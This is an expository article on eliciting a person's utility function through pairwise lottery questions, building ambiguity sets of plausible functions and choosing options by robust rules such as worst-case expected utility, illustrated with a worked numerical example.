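# Eliciting Preferences with Pairwise Questions to Narrow the Set of Plausible Utility Functions

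## Why one utility function is hard to pin down

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value, so that an adviser, a computer program or the people themselves can pick the option that suits them best. Economists, market researchers and decision analysts all practice it, usually to learn a utility function u, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The answers to a questionnaire rarely determine this function completely. Researchers in one branch of the field therefore keep every utility function that agrees with the answers so far, ask further questions to rule more of them out, and look for a decision that does well under the functions that remain.

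### Lotteries and expected utility

Most choices that justify a questionnaire have uncertain results. In decision theory, a lottery is any option whose outcomes occur with stated probabilities, such as an investment, a surgical operation or an actual lottery ticket. A sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If lottery X gives x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise, then E[u(X)] = p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)·u(x₂). Under expected utility theory, a person finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

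Nobody has to believe that people carry such numbers in their heads. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, list four such axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
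- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly, so for any middling outcome there is some chance of the best outcome (with the worst as the alternative) that the person finds exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, writes this as a formula: X is at least as good as Y exactly when αX + (1 − α)Z is at least as good as αY + (1 − α)Z, for every α between 0 and 1.

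The axioms do not fix the scale of u. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes every expected utility E[u(X)] to a·E[u(X)] + b, which leaves all the rankings the same. Analysts therefore fix two values by convention, usually 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, which gives the values in between a concrete meaning. For example, if a decision maker will end up with between 0 and 100 dollars, then u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. A lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.6, so u(40) = 0.6 means that this person values the lottery and a certain 40 dollars equally.

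Those 40 dollars are the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision maker values as much as the lottery. Since the lottery pays 60 dollars on average, this person would give up 20 dollars of average payoff to avoid the risk. This risk aversion corresponds to a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. On a graph, a straight line between two points of a concave curve never rises above the curve. For a lottery between two amounts, the line's height at the average payoff is the lottery's expected utility, and the curve's height there is the utility of receiving the average for sure. A person with a concave u therefore never prefers a lottery to its average payoff.

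### What a single answer reveals

To measure u(40) directly, an analyst would have to ask the respondent for the exact probability at which the lottery and the 40 dollars feel equal. Chen and colleagues use an easier format that goes back to early experiments on utility, in which the respondent only has to choose between a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes.

Suppose the question offers 40 dollars for sure or a 50% chance of 100 dollars, and the respondent takes the 40. Then

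u(40) ≥ 0.5·u(100) + 0.5·u(0) = 0.5.

The answer establishes only this inequality. A respondent with u(40) = 0.51 and one with u(40) = 0.95 would both have taken the money. A second question, with a 75% chance of 100 dollars, could show whether u(40) is above or below 0.75, and further questions could keep halving the interval. But ten questions about this one amount would still leave an interval about a thousandth wide, and they would tell the analyst nothing about u(20) or u(70) beyond what the assumed shape of the curve implies.

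Questions in real surveys have the same limit. *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous* (Delage and Li, 2015) quotes a risk-tolerance item of the kind that financial planners use. A game-show contestant can take 1,000 dollars in cash, a 50% chance of 5,000, a 25% chance of 10,000 or a 5% chance of 100,000. Taking the cash suggests fairly strong caution, since someone with the utility function u(x) = √x would have chosen the 50% chance of 5,000. But it establishes only that u(1,000) is at least half of u(5,000), a quarter of u(10,000) and a twentieth of u(100,000), and a great many utility functions satisfy all three inequalities.

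### The case against fitting one curve

Textbook methods settle on one utility function by assuming its shape. One method is to measure u at a few amounts and join the points, most simply with straight lines. Another is to pick a formula with one adjustable number, such as the exponential curve u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / (1 − e^(−100a)), and set a to match the answers. Chen and colleagues review several designs for automated investment advisers that likewise elicit only a single coefficient of risk aversion.

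Grant the analyst more than any one choice could supply, an exact measurement of u(40) = 0.6. Straight lines through the three known points then give u(20) = 0.30. The exponential curve through the same points has a ≈ 0.0167 and gives u(20) ≈ 0.35. Both curves are increasing and concave, and both match the data perfectly. Now offer the decision maker either 20 dollars for sure or a one-in-three chance of 100 dollars. By the straight lines the lottery is better, 0.33 against 0.30. By the exponential curve the sure 20 dollars are better, 0.35 against 0.33. Nor do these two curves mark the limits of what is possible. Any value of u(20) from 0.30 to about 0.47 fits a concave curve through the three points. (A higher value would leave the curve rising more slowly between 20 and 40 than it does on average between 40 and 100, which concavity forbids.)

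Armbruster and Delage made this objection in 2015, in the paper that gave the field much of its present form. Chen and colleagues summarize it in two parts: an analyst who does not assume a formula often cannot identify the utility function from comparisons between lotteries, and acting on one approximation while ignoring other plausible functions nearby is risky. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, find similar problems with the established assessment methods. Parametric formulas presuppose the shape of the curve. Even the UTA method, which infers utilities from a person's ranking of alternatives, cannot identify one function without exhaustive questioning.

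A single fitted curve is easy to produce and always yields a recommendation, which is often right. In the example, on every concave curve through the measured point, 20 dollars is better than a 25% chance of 100 dollars and worse than a 50% chance. The curves give different recommendations only when the chance is between 30% and about 47%. But an analyst with only one curve cannot tell whether a decision falls in that range.

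Keeping many functions also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues warn that decisions based on the worst of them can be overconservative when the set is large. If the questioning ends early, they still pick one "nominal" function, but they first locate the extremes between which it must lie. Another way to use partial answers is to assign each candidate function a probability, as Chajewska and colleagues did in 2000, according to Delage and Li. This avoids relying only on the worst case, but somebody has to supply the starting probabilities, and with few answers the recommendation may depend largely on them.

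### Keeping every function that fits

The ambiguity set contains all the utility functions that fit the assumptions and the answers given so far. After the one answer in the example, and assuming risk aversion, it contains every increasing concave u with u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(40) ≥ 0.5. A comparison between two lotteries is settled only if every function in the set gives the same lottery a higher expected utility. A lottery has a range of certainty equivalents instead of one. Even if u(40) is known to be exactly 0.6, an equal chance of 100 dollars or nothing could be worth anything from 25 to about 33 dollars.

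Such a set can describe one decision maker whose preferences the analyst knows only in part, or a group whose members have different utility functions. Nau gives both as reasons for doing without the completeness axiom. He adds that a person's own ability to discriminate between options may be limited, which complicates the first interpretation. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, illustrate this with a patient who must choose between a treatment that gives 20 more years of life at 70% quality and one that gives 15 years at 90%. These amount to 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, yet the patient may have no clear preference. They measure this kind of indecision by the distance between the lowest and highest sure amounts that a person cannot rank against a given lottery.

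If the analyst just doesn't know the patient's preferences, good questions should shrink the set toward one utility function. But if the patient has no settled preference, there may be no single function to find, and the answer to a forced choice between the treatments could be close to random. Chen and colleagues assume the easier case, in which a true utility function exists and stays the same throughout the questioning.

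### How the approach developed

Even von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, they allowed that it might be more realistic to admit people who can neither state a preference between two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory without the assumption, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. One of his theorems was false as printed, but Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, showed that it holds for preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions and for preferences that satisfy a stronger continuity condition.

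A single utility function cannot express incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of functions can express it, with X counted as at least as good as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as high a value as Y. Nau credits this representation to Aumann and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004).

Unanimity leaves many pairs unranked, but people still have to choose. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, described a conservative decision maker who considers many utility functions and judges each lottery by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. He also stated conditions on preferences that were meant to guarantee this description, but Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, found a counterexample with only three outcomes. Replacing the minimum with an infimum, the greatest lower bound,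 which the expected utilities may approach without any of them reaching it, fixes the result. The original version fails where the functions would have to become steeper without limit. Chen and colleagues start from normalized concave functions with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply they can rise. Some function in such a set always attains the worst value, so the error does not undermine the practical methods.

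Computer scientists had a more practical reason to use sets of utility functions. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) wanted software that could recommend product configurations to users with different tastes. They argued that users may lack the ability and patience to supply full utility information, and that a good decision often needs only a small part of it. Their software would keep bounds on the user's utilities and recommend the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the utility lost if another option is better under the user's true utility function.

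Operations researchers took up Maccheroni's worst-case rule about a decade after he published it. Hu and Mehrotra (2015) applied it to sets of concave functions in *Robust decision making over a set of random targets or risk-averse utilities*. They used an equivalence between utilities and targets, in which an increasing function that runs from 0 to 1 can also describe the probability that an outcome meets an uncertain target. For example, u(40) = 0.6 means a 60% chance that 40 dollars is enough. The expected utility of a lottery is then its probability of meeting the target. Hu and colleagues later dropped the concavity requirement.

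Armbruster and Delage built their set from a respondent's choices between pairs of lotteries. According to *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), they also showed that, under mild conditions, finding the option with the best worst case reduces to a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. This approach is called preference robust optimization. Researchers have since extended it beyond expected utility. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) applies it to prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities.

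### The steps in order

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes elicitation as a loop in which the analyst starts with an ambiguity set, designs a question, observes the choice and updates the set. The steps below also include the decision itself.

1. Fix the range of outcomes, set u to 0 at the worst and 1 at the best, and write down what seems safe to assume about its shape. Add an inequality for each answer already in hand.
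2. Find the option that does best under the least favorable function in the set, or the one with the smallest worst-case regret.
3. If too much still depends on which function is the true one, choose another pairwise question and put it to the respondent.
4. Use the answer to remove the functions that conflict with it, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when another question is no longer worth the respondent's time.

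Respondents sometimes give answers that differ from their true preferences. One such error can remove the true utility function at step 4, so the analyst has to allow for mistakes. If the decision belongs to a group, the analyst must also combine its members' answers before making the choice at step 2.

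## Turning assumptions and answers into a set of utility functions

Building an ambiguity set starts with choosing which utility functions to consider, for instance only increasing ones. A false assumption can rule out the true utility function just as a mistaken answer can, and it does so before the respondent has answered anything. So it makes sense to use a few early questions to test the assumptions.

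The numerical example in this section comes from Chen and colleagues. Outcomes run from 0 to 1 and can be read as fractions of 100 dollars, so 0.1 means 10 dollars. The respondent's true utility function, which the analyst does not know, is u(y) = (1 − e^(−9.5y)) / (1 − e^(−9.5)). This respondent is extremely cautious: u(0.1) is about 0.61, so 10 dollars for sure is worth as much to them as about a 61% chance of 100 dollars.

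### Fixing the scale

The normalization u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 is mostly a convention, but it assumes that the respondent prefers the best outcome to the worst, which one question can check, and that every payoff lies between 0 and 1. If a later option has a payoff of 1.5, the set contains no information about its utility, and the analyst has to choose new endpoints. This changes the meaning of every other number on the utility scale, including any limit on how steeply u may rise.

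Only two values of a utility function can be fixed by convention. In their version for gains and losses, Chen and colleagues set three, with −1 at the largest loss, 0 at the status quo and 1 at the largest gain. Fixing the third value means assuming that the respondent is indifferent between the status quo and an even chance of the largest loss or the largest gain, since both then have expected utility 0. Many people would refuse a coin flip between winning and losing 1,000 dollars. The analyst could choose the largest loss so that the respondent is indifferent, but this works only if no option risks losing more. Otherwise it is safer to fix only the utilities of the largest loss and the largest gain and treat the utility of the status quo as another unknown.

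### More is better

An increasing utility function means that the respondent never prefers less to more. Most authors require only that u never falls, so it may be flat in places. For money, two or three direct comparisons are usually enough to check this.

The assumption is much less safe for outcomes with an ideal level somewhere in the middle, such as the temperature of an office or the hours of a part-time job. If the analyst assumes that utility increases with temperature, every function in the set ranks an office at 30 degrees at least as high as one at 22. Further questions cannot correct this, because a respondent who truthfully says that 22 degrees is better rules out every function in the set.

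### Aversion to risk

A respondent with a concave utility function never prefers a lottery to receiving its average payoff for sure. The analyst can therefore check the assumption of concavity by offering 0.5 for sure against an even chance of 1 or 0, then repeating the test with smaller stakes elsewhere in the range, such as 0.2 for sure against an even chance of 0.1 or 0.3. If the respondent truly prefers the lottery in any of these questions, the function is not concave, but choosing the sure amount every time doesn't prove concavity, however many questions are asked, because the curve could still bend upward between the amounts tested.

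Concavity is the most useful of the usual assumptions, but also the most harmful if it is false. A concave utility curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, so the analyst can draw conclusions about amounts that were not in any question. If the respondent is not risk-averse over the whole range of amounts, those conclusions can be wrong even when every answer is correct.

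### Gains and losses

Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. An S-shaped utility function represents this pattern because it is concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Two questions test for it. A respondent with this function should prefer a sure gain of 0.5 to an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing, but should prefer an even chance of losing 1 or nothing to a sure loss of 0.5.

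The two halves of the curve meet only at the reference point, the outcome that the respondent regards as neither a gain nor a loss. Once the values at the reference point and both ends are fixed, an answer that bounds the utility of a loss does not constrain the curve for gains, so Chen and colleagues treat the two halves separately. They replace u(y) with −u(−y) in the loss half, which makes it concave, and then apply the same methods to both halves.

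Their method takes the reference point as given, but that is the assumption most likely to be wrong in an S-shaped set. Someone who had counted on a bonus of 0.2 may experience 0.1 as a loss and gamble to avoid it, while an analyst who put the reference point at 0 would assume they are risk-averse there. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, point out that analysts typically do not know where a utility function changes between convex and concave, even if they know its general shape. The shape can also be more complicated, with a convex stretch between two concave ones. They therefore assume only that u does not decrease. This avoids imposing a wrong shape, but each answer then rules out fewer utility functions.

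### A limit on steepness

A Lipschitz bound L means that a change of δ in the outcome changes utility by at most L·δ. With L = 10, an extra 0.01 is worth at most as much to the respondent as a 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. Since u rises from 0 to 1 over a range of length 1, L must be at least 1.

A concave function is steepest at the worst outcome, so the analyst should test the bound on the slope there. The analyst can offer a choice between a sure 0.05 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0. If the respondent takes the sure amount, then u(0.05) ≥ 0.6, so the average slope between 0 and 0.05 is at least 12, which refutes L = 10. Choosing the gamble is consistent with the bound but does not prove it, just as passing the concavity test does not prove concavity.

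Answers sometimes reveal that a bound is too low. With L = 5, u(0.1) could be at most 0.5. But the respondent in the example prefers 0.1 for sure to a 55% chance of 1, which implies that u(0.1) is at least 0.55, so the set would be empty. With L = 6, u(0.1) could be as high as 0.6, and the same answer would leave the interval from 0.55 to 0.6. The analyst could not tell from this answer that the interval excludes the true value of 0.61.

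Chen and colleagues call the condition mild, but their method needs a specific number for L. Zhang and colleagues object to that requirement because the function whose steepness L limits is unknown. They assume only that some bound exists. Even this assumption excludes a few common utility functions, such as u(y) = √y on a range that extends down to zero, because its slope grows without limit as y approaches 0.

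In the concave case, at least, a simple way to choose L is to err on the high side. Before the first question, the area between the highest and lowest possible curves is ½(1 − 1/L), so raising L from 10 to 100 increases it only from 0.45 to 0.495. Even if the true function is √y, the set with L = 10 contains a function that never differs from it by more than 0.025. That function equals 10y up to y = 0.01 and √y from there.

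### Prudence

Prudence concerns where a person would rather face a risk. Suppose the respondent will receive 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chances and must accept an extra coin flip, which adds or subtracts 0.2, in one of the two cases. A prudent person attaches the coin flip to the 0.7, where there is more to fall back on. The resulting lotteries have the same average and the same variance, so the choice tests prudence separately from ordinary aversion to risk. The respondent passes if

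u(0.9) − 2u(0.7) + 2u(0.3) − u(0.1) ≥ 0.

For a smooth function, prudence means that the third derivative is never negative. The slope of a concave, prudent u falls quickly at first and then more gently. Logarithms, square roots and the exponential curve of the example are all prudent. Assuming prudence can shrink the set considerably. Concavity and L = 10 alone allow u(0.1) to be as high as 1, but the slope would then have to drop from 10 to 0 all at once. Prudence requires the slope to decline gradually, which limits u(0.1) to 0.75.

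People with a fixed goal can violate the assumption of prudence. Consider a respondent who needs 0.6 for a purchase, has no use for more, and values smaller amounts in proportion. This person should attach the coin flip to the 0.3, because 0.7 is enough for the purchase and losing 0.2 of it would leave too little. The expected utility is 0.75 with the flip on the 0.3 and about 0.71 with the flip on the 0.7. An analyst who assumed prudence would recommend the flip on the 0.7 with complete confidence, even though it is the worse lottery for this person.

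### What an answer adds

Let W and Y be two lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be all the outcomes that appear in either. If the respondent prefers W, then E[u(W)] ≥ E[u(Y)], or, written out,

Σⱼ (P[W = yⱼ] − P[Y = yⱼ])·u(yⱼ) ≥ 0.

The analyst chose the probabilities, so only the utilities are unknown, and each is multiplied by a known number. The inequality is therefore linear in the unknowns, no matter how curved u is. If the respondent prefers Y, the inequality reverses.

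Some questions produce inequalities that are easier to interpret than others. Suppose the respondent prefers an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 to a sure 0.4. Then 0.5·u(0.2) + 0.5·u(0.8) ≥ u(0.4), which relates three unknown values but doesn't directly bound any of them. Chen and colleagues always compare a sure amount r with a lottery between the worst and best outcomes. Since u(0) and u(1) are already fixed, the answer simplifies to u(r) ≥ p or u(r) ≤ p, where p is the probability of the best outcome.

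Linear inequalities also make the ambiguity set convex, as Wu and colleagues state for utility functions of two attributes. If two functions fit all the answers, so does any weighted average of them. The possible values of u(0.5), for example, therefore form an interval, and the analyst needs to find only its two ends. Such intervals do not fully describe the set, because a function may lie within the permitted interval at every outcome and still fail to be concave.

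Respondents sometimes say that they have no preference, and researchers handle this differently. Zhang and colleagues allow the analyst to record either option as the choice. Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, multiply both sides of the inequality by zero, which amounts to dropping the question. A third possibility is to replace the inequality with an equation. In the example, "equally good" would then fix u(0.1) at 0.55, which is much more information than an ordinary answer gives. The equation is justified only if the respondent means that the two options have the same value. If the respondent cannot compare them, it is better to drop the question.

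Circumstances can change the answers too. Liu and colleagues describe an investor who tolerates more volatility in a rising market than in a falling one. They build a separate set of utility functions for each history of events, and the investor may answer the same questionnaire differently after each. An analyst who keeps a single set assumes that preferences will not change between the questionnaire and the decision.

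### Why a few values are enough

A utility function has a value at every outcome in the range, so there are infinitely many unknowns. Theorem 3.1 of Armbruster and Delage reduces the problem for concave functions to a finite one. The finite problem uses a sorted list of points, y₁ < y₂ < … < y_N, which contains every outcome that appears in a question and the two endpoints of the range. In the question format of Chen and colleagues, each question adds at most one new outcome, so ten questions require at most 12 points.

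The theorem uses two variables for each point. The first, αⱼ, is the utility u(yⱼ). The second, βⱼ, is the slope of the curve at yⱼ. (At a kink, any slope between those on the two sides will do.) With the normalization used here, the constraints are:

- α₁ = 0 and α_N = 1, which fix the scale.
- Σⱼ P[W = yⱼ]·αⱼ ≥ Σⱼ P[Y = yⱼ]·αⱼ, for every question in which the respondent preferred W to Y.
- βⱼ₊₁·(yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ) ≤ αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ ≤ βⱼ·(yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ), for each pair of neighboring points. The average slope between two points then lies between the slopes at its ends, so the curve never gets steeper.
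- βⱼ ≥ 0, which keeps u from falling. A Lipschitz bound adds β₁ ≤ L.

Every function in the ambiguity set gives numbers that satisfy these constraints. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy them belong to at least one function in the set, which can be constructed by joining the points with straight lines. This function is increasing and concave, and it agrees with all the answers because they depend only on utilities at the listed points. An analyst can therefore check whether any utility function fits the questionnaire by looking for N pairs of numbers that satisfy the constraints.

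The straight lines also give the lowest value that u can take between the points, since no concave curve through the same points can go below them. To find this value at a payoff x, the theorem uses another line, v·x + w with v ≥ 0, that must pass on or above every listed point, so that v·yⱼ + w ≥ αⱼ for every j. The lowest such line at x touches the lowest concave curve there. For example, if the points are (0, 0), (0.1, 0.55) and (1, 1), the best line for x = 0.5 is 0.5x + 0.5, which gives 0.75. The analyst does not have to specify in advance which two points x lies between, which matters when x depends on a decision not yet made. The theorem uses one such line for each possible payoff of an option, and a single linear program then finds the option's lowest expected utility.

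The upper limit on the possible values is slightly more complicated. Chen and colleagues prove that it consists of at most two straight pieces between neighboring points. At each outcome, some function in the set reaches this limit, but it need not be the same function every time.

Prudence is harder to impose this way. The slope of a prudent function must decline gradually, but the slope of a piecewise linear function drops suddenly at each corner. Joining the points with straight lines can therefore produce a function outside the set, so the analyst has to impose prudence approximately, for instance on a fine grid of outcomes.

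Without concavity, straight lines between neighboring points are no longer a lower limit on the utility function, only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues take the increases in utility from each point to the next as their unknowns. These must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and each answer puts a linear constraint on them. The error from using straight lines is at most L times the widest gap between neighboring points. This guarantee is weak, since with L = 10 it takes a thousand equal intervals to ensure an error below about 0.01. A coarse grid can also make an honest answer look impossible. If the only points are 0, 0.5 and 1, a straight line gives u(0.1) = 0.2·u(0.5), which cannot exceed 0.2, so no function on the grid fits a respondent who prefers 0.1 for sure to a 55% chance of 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding the outcomes of each new lottery to the grid.

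### The first answer in the example

Assume that u is increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 10. Before any questions are asked, concavity implies that u(y) ≥ y. The Lipschitz bound implies that u(y) ≤ 10y, and u(y) ≤ 1 because u is increasing. The curve must therefore lie in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.1, 1) and (1, 1), which has an area of 0.45. The range of possible values is widest at y = 0.1, where u can be anything from 0.1 to 1.

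Chen and colleagues therefore ask about this outcome and choose the probability that splits the range of its possible utilities in half. The respondent chooses between 0.1 for sure and a 55% chance of 1, with nothing otherwise. Choosing the sure amount means u(0.1) ≥ 0.55.

The curve must now lie on or above the line from (0.1, 0.55) to (1, 1). At 0.5 that line has height 0.55 + 0.45·(0.4/0.9) = 0.75, so the lower bound there rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the question did not involve 0.5. The upper bound does not change. The area between the bounds halves, from 0.45 to 0.225.

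If the respondent had taken the lottery instead, the answer would have implied u(0.1) ≤ 0.55 and lowered the upper bound near 0.1. Beyond 0.1, a concave curve cannot rise faster than its average rate up to 0.1, so it must stay on or below 5.5y. That line reaches 1 at about y = 0.18, so the answer would not rule out any utility values from there on.

| | Before the question | Respondent takes 0.1 for sure | Respondent takes the lottery |
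|---|---|---|---|
| Range of u(0.1) | 0.10 to 1 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| Range of u(0.15) | 0.15 to 1 | 0.575 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.825 |
| Range of u(0.5) | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Area between the bounds | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.42 |
| Same area without assuming concavity | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Either answer to the first question halves the range of possible utilities at 0.1, but only one halves the area. The respondent in the example gives that answer, which requires unusual caution. Someone with the utility function √y, who is already quite averse to risk, has u(0.1) ≈ 0.32 and would take the lottery. That answer would reduce the area by only about 6%.

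After that answer, no function in the set follows the whole upper bound. The bound rises steeply to about 0.53, flattens out before 0.1 and then steepens again, which no concave function can do. A function that is as high as possible just before 0.1 has to stay low just after it. The area between the bounds therefore overstates how much the utility function can still vary.

The table's last row shows how much of the result depends on concavity. Without it, the lower bound at 0.5 after the sure choice would be 0.55, because u could stay flat after 0.1 and climb only near the end of the range. Concavity alone raises the bound to 0.75, and for some respondents that would be wrong. Suppose someone badly needs 10 dollars for food and has no use for more unless it approaches the 100-dollar price of a train ticket home. Their utility rises to 0.6 at 0.1, stays there until 0.8 and then climbs to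 1. They truthfully take the sure 0.1, and the analyst concludes that 0.5 for sure is better for them than a 70% chance of 1, since 0.75 is more than 0.7. But their utility at 0.5 is 0.6, so the lottery is better.

A direct test would have revealed the problem. This person prefers an even chance of 0.6 or 1, with expected utility 0.8, to a sure 0.8, whose utility is only 0.6. Asking one such question is worth the small effort because every later step will rely on the bound.

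### Sets defined by moments or by a nominal function

Constraints can also come from sources other than pairwise answers. Hu and Mehrotra interpret utility as the probability of meeting an uncertain target T, which suggests a more general form of constraint called a moment-type condition. It limits the average of some function of T, such as T itself or its square. Liu and colleagues note that this framework includes both pairwise comparisons and certainty equivalents. In the example, the respondent's choice means that T is 0.1 or less with a probability of at least 55%.

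Other moment conditions concern the whole curve. The mean of T equals 1 minus the area under u, so an upper limit of 0.3 on the mean requires an area of at least 0.7. A respondent could reveal this by choosing a random amount between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, over a 70% chance of 1. The random amount has infinitely many possible outcomes, so the exact reduction to the outcomes in the questions no longer applies. *Utility Preference Robust Optimization with Moment-Type Information Structure* replaces the functions in such a set with piecewise linear ones and bounds the resulting error in both the set and the decision based on it. It also shows how much small errors in the elicited data can change the set.

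An analyst may instead start from a single plausible function, the nominal utility function, and include in the set every function within a distance r of it. Liu and colleagues describe a simple way to obtain the nominal function. The analyst asks the respondent to score several outcomes, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and joins them with straight lines. The choice of r reflects how much the analyst trusts the scores. Shape assumptions and a Lipschitz bound can narrow the set further.

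The definition of distance matters as much as the maximum distance allowed, r. Suppose the scores give utilities of 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 at the outcomes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the analyst sets r = 0.05. If distance means the largest vertical gap between two curves, u(0.1) must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. If it means the area between them, known as the Kantorovich distance, u(0.1) could be as low as 0.4, because a large gap over a short interval adds little area. Some functions in the set would then prefer a 45% chance of 1 (and otherwise 0) to a sure 0.1, whereas under the vertical-gap definition no function prefers even a 56% chance by more than 0.01 in expected utility.

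Small changes in the inputs change a set of this kind only slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that two such sets differ by no more than the distance between their nominal functions plus the difference between their radii. The weak point is the radius, which no particular answer supports. If it is too small, the set excludes the true function, and if it is too large, the scores barely narrow the set. In a set built from pairwise answers, by contrast, the analyst can trace every limit to one of the respondent's choices or to an assumption about shape. An analyst can also use both methods, with scores to obtain a rough first set and pairwise questions to narrow it.

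## Choosing an option when several utility functions remain plausible

After the first answer in the example, the analyst knows that u is increasing and concave, that its slope never exceeds 10 and that u(0.1) ≥ 0.55. Suppose the questions end here and the respondent has to choose between two options. X pays 0.3 ($30) for sure, and Y pays 0.1 ($10) or 1 ($100) with equal chances.

The functions in the ambiguity set disagree about this choice. The lowest one climbs to 0.55 at 0.1 and then runs in a straight line to 1. It gives X a utility of 0.65 and Y an expected utility of 0.775. Another function also has the value 0.55 at 0.1 but already reaches 1 at 0.3, so it gives X a utility of 1 and Y, again, 0.775. Researchers have proposed four main rules for choosing in such cases:

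- Beat a benchmark: accept an option only if every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility as some reference option.
- Maximize worst-case expected utility: find the lowest expected utility that any function gives each option, and choose the option for which this number is highest.
- Maximize the worst-case certainty equivalent: do the same with each option's certainty equivalent.
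- Minimize the largest regret: find the most utility that the respondent could lose by taking each option instead of the best alternative, and choose the option for which this loss is smallest.

| | X: 0.3 for sure | Y: even chance of 0.1 or 1 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 0.65 | 0.775 | Y |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | 0.3 | about 0.1 | X |
| Largest regret | 0.125 | 0.225 | X |
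| Expected utility under the respondent's true function | 0.94 | 0.81 | X |

*Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods that represent a person's preferences as a set of utility functions. Most of them recommend the option with the highest worst-case utility or the lowest worst-case regret. In marketing research, however, Toubia and colleagues treated every function in the set as equally likely and recommended the option that was best under a function near the set's center.

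### Beating a benchmark

Let B be a benchmark, such as the respondent's current investments. An option A passes if E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] is at least zero for every utility function u in the set. For a given A and B, one linear program finds the lowest value of this difference over the set.

Before any questions are answered, this requirement is called stochastic dominance. When the set contains all increasing functions, A passes if it is at least as likely as B to exceed any given amount (first-order dominance). When the functions must also be concave, A passes if, for every target amount, its average shortfall below the target is no larger than B's (second-order dominance). Each answer removes functions, so an option has fewer to satisfy. For example, a benchmark that gives a 60% chance of 1 and otherwise 0 has an expected utility of 0.6. Before the first question, the expected utility could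 be as low as 0.3 for X and 0.55 for Y, so neither option passes. After the first answer, the lowest values are 0.65 and 0.775, so both pass.

The requirement does not depend on how the analyst scales the utility functions, because multiplying a function by a positive number never changes the sign of a difference in expected utility. It also guarantees that an investor who switches only to portfolios that pass will not end up with a lower expected utility, as long as the true function is in the set.

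But several options may pass, or none except the benchmark itself. Armbruster and Delage therefore use the requirement as a constraint and let the analyst maximize something else, such as the average payoff, among the options that pass. The advice also depends heavily on the benchmark. If the respondent already owns X, Y fails the test, and if they already own Y, X fails it. Either way, they are advised to keep what they have, even though their preferences are the same.

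### Worst-case expected utility

X's worst-case utility of 0.65 means that, under every function in the set, 30 dollars for sure is at least as good as a 65% chance of 100 dollars. An option's worst-case utility is the largest chance of the best outcome that the option is certain to match, and the worst-case utility rule selects the option for which this chance is highest.

When there are only a few options, the analyst can solve one linear program for each. But an investor can divide savings among shares in infinitely many ways, so the analyst has to maximize, over all portfolios, a number that is itself a minimum over utility functions. In linear programming, every minimization problem has a dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner minimization with its dual turns both steps into maximizations, which a solver can carry out together. If the payoffs depend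 linearly on the decision, as they do for a portfolio, the result is a single linear program.

Solving the dual gives the strongest proof that an option is worth at least a certain amount. For X, the proof has two steps. First, a risk-averse respondent finds 0.3 for sure at least as good as a lottery that pays 0.1 with probability 7/9 and 1 with probability 2/9, because the lottery's average is also 0.3. Second, the respondent's answer showed that 0.1 is at least as good as a 55% chance of 1, and replacing the 0.1 with that chance makes the total probability of getting 1 equal to 7/9 × 0.55 + 2/9 = 0.65. No proof can give a higher bound, because the lowest function in the set gives X exactly 0.65.

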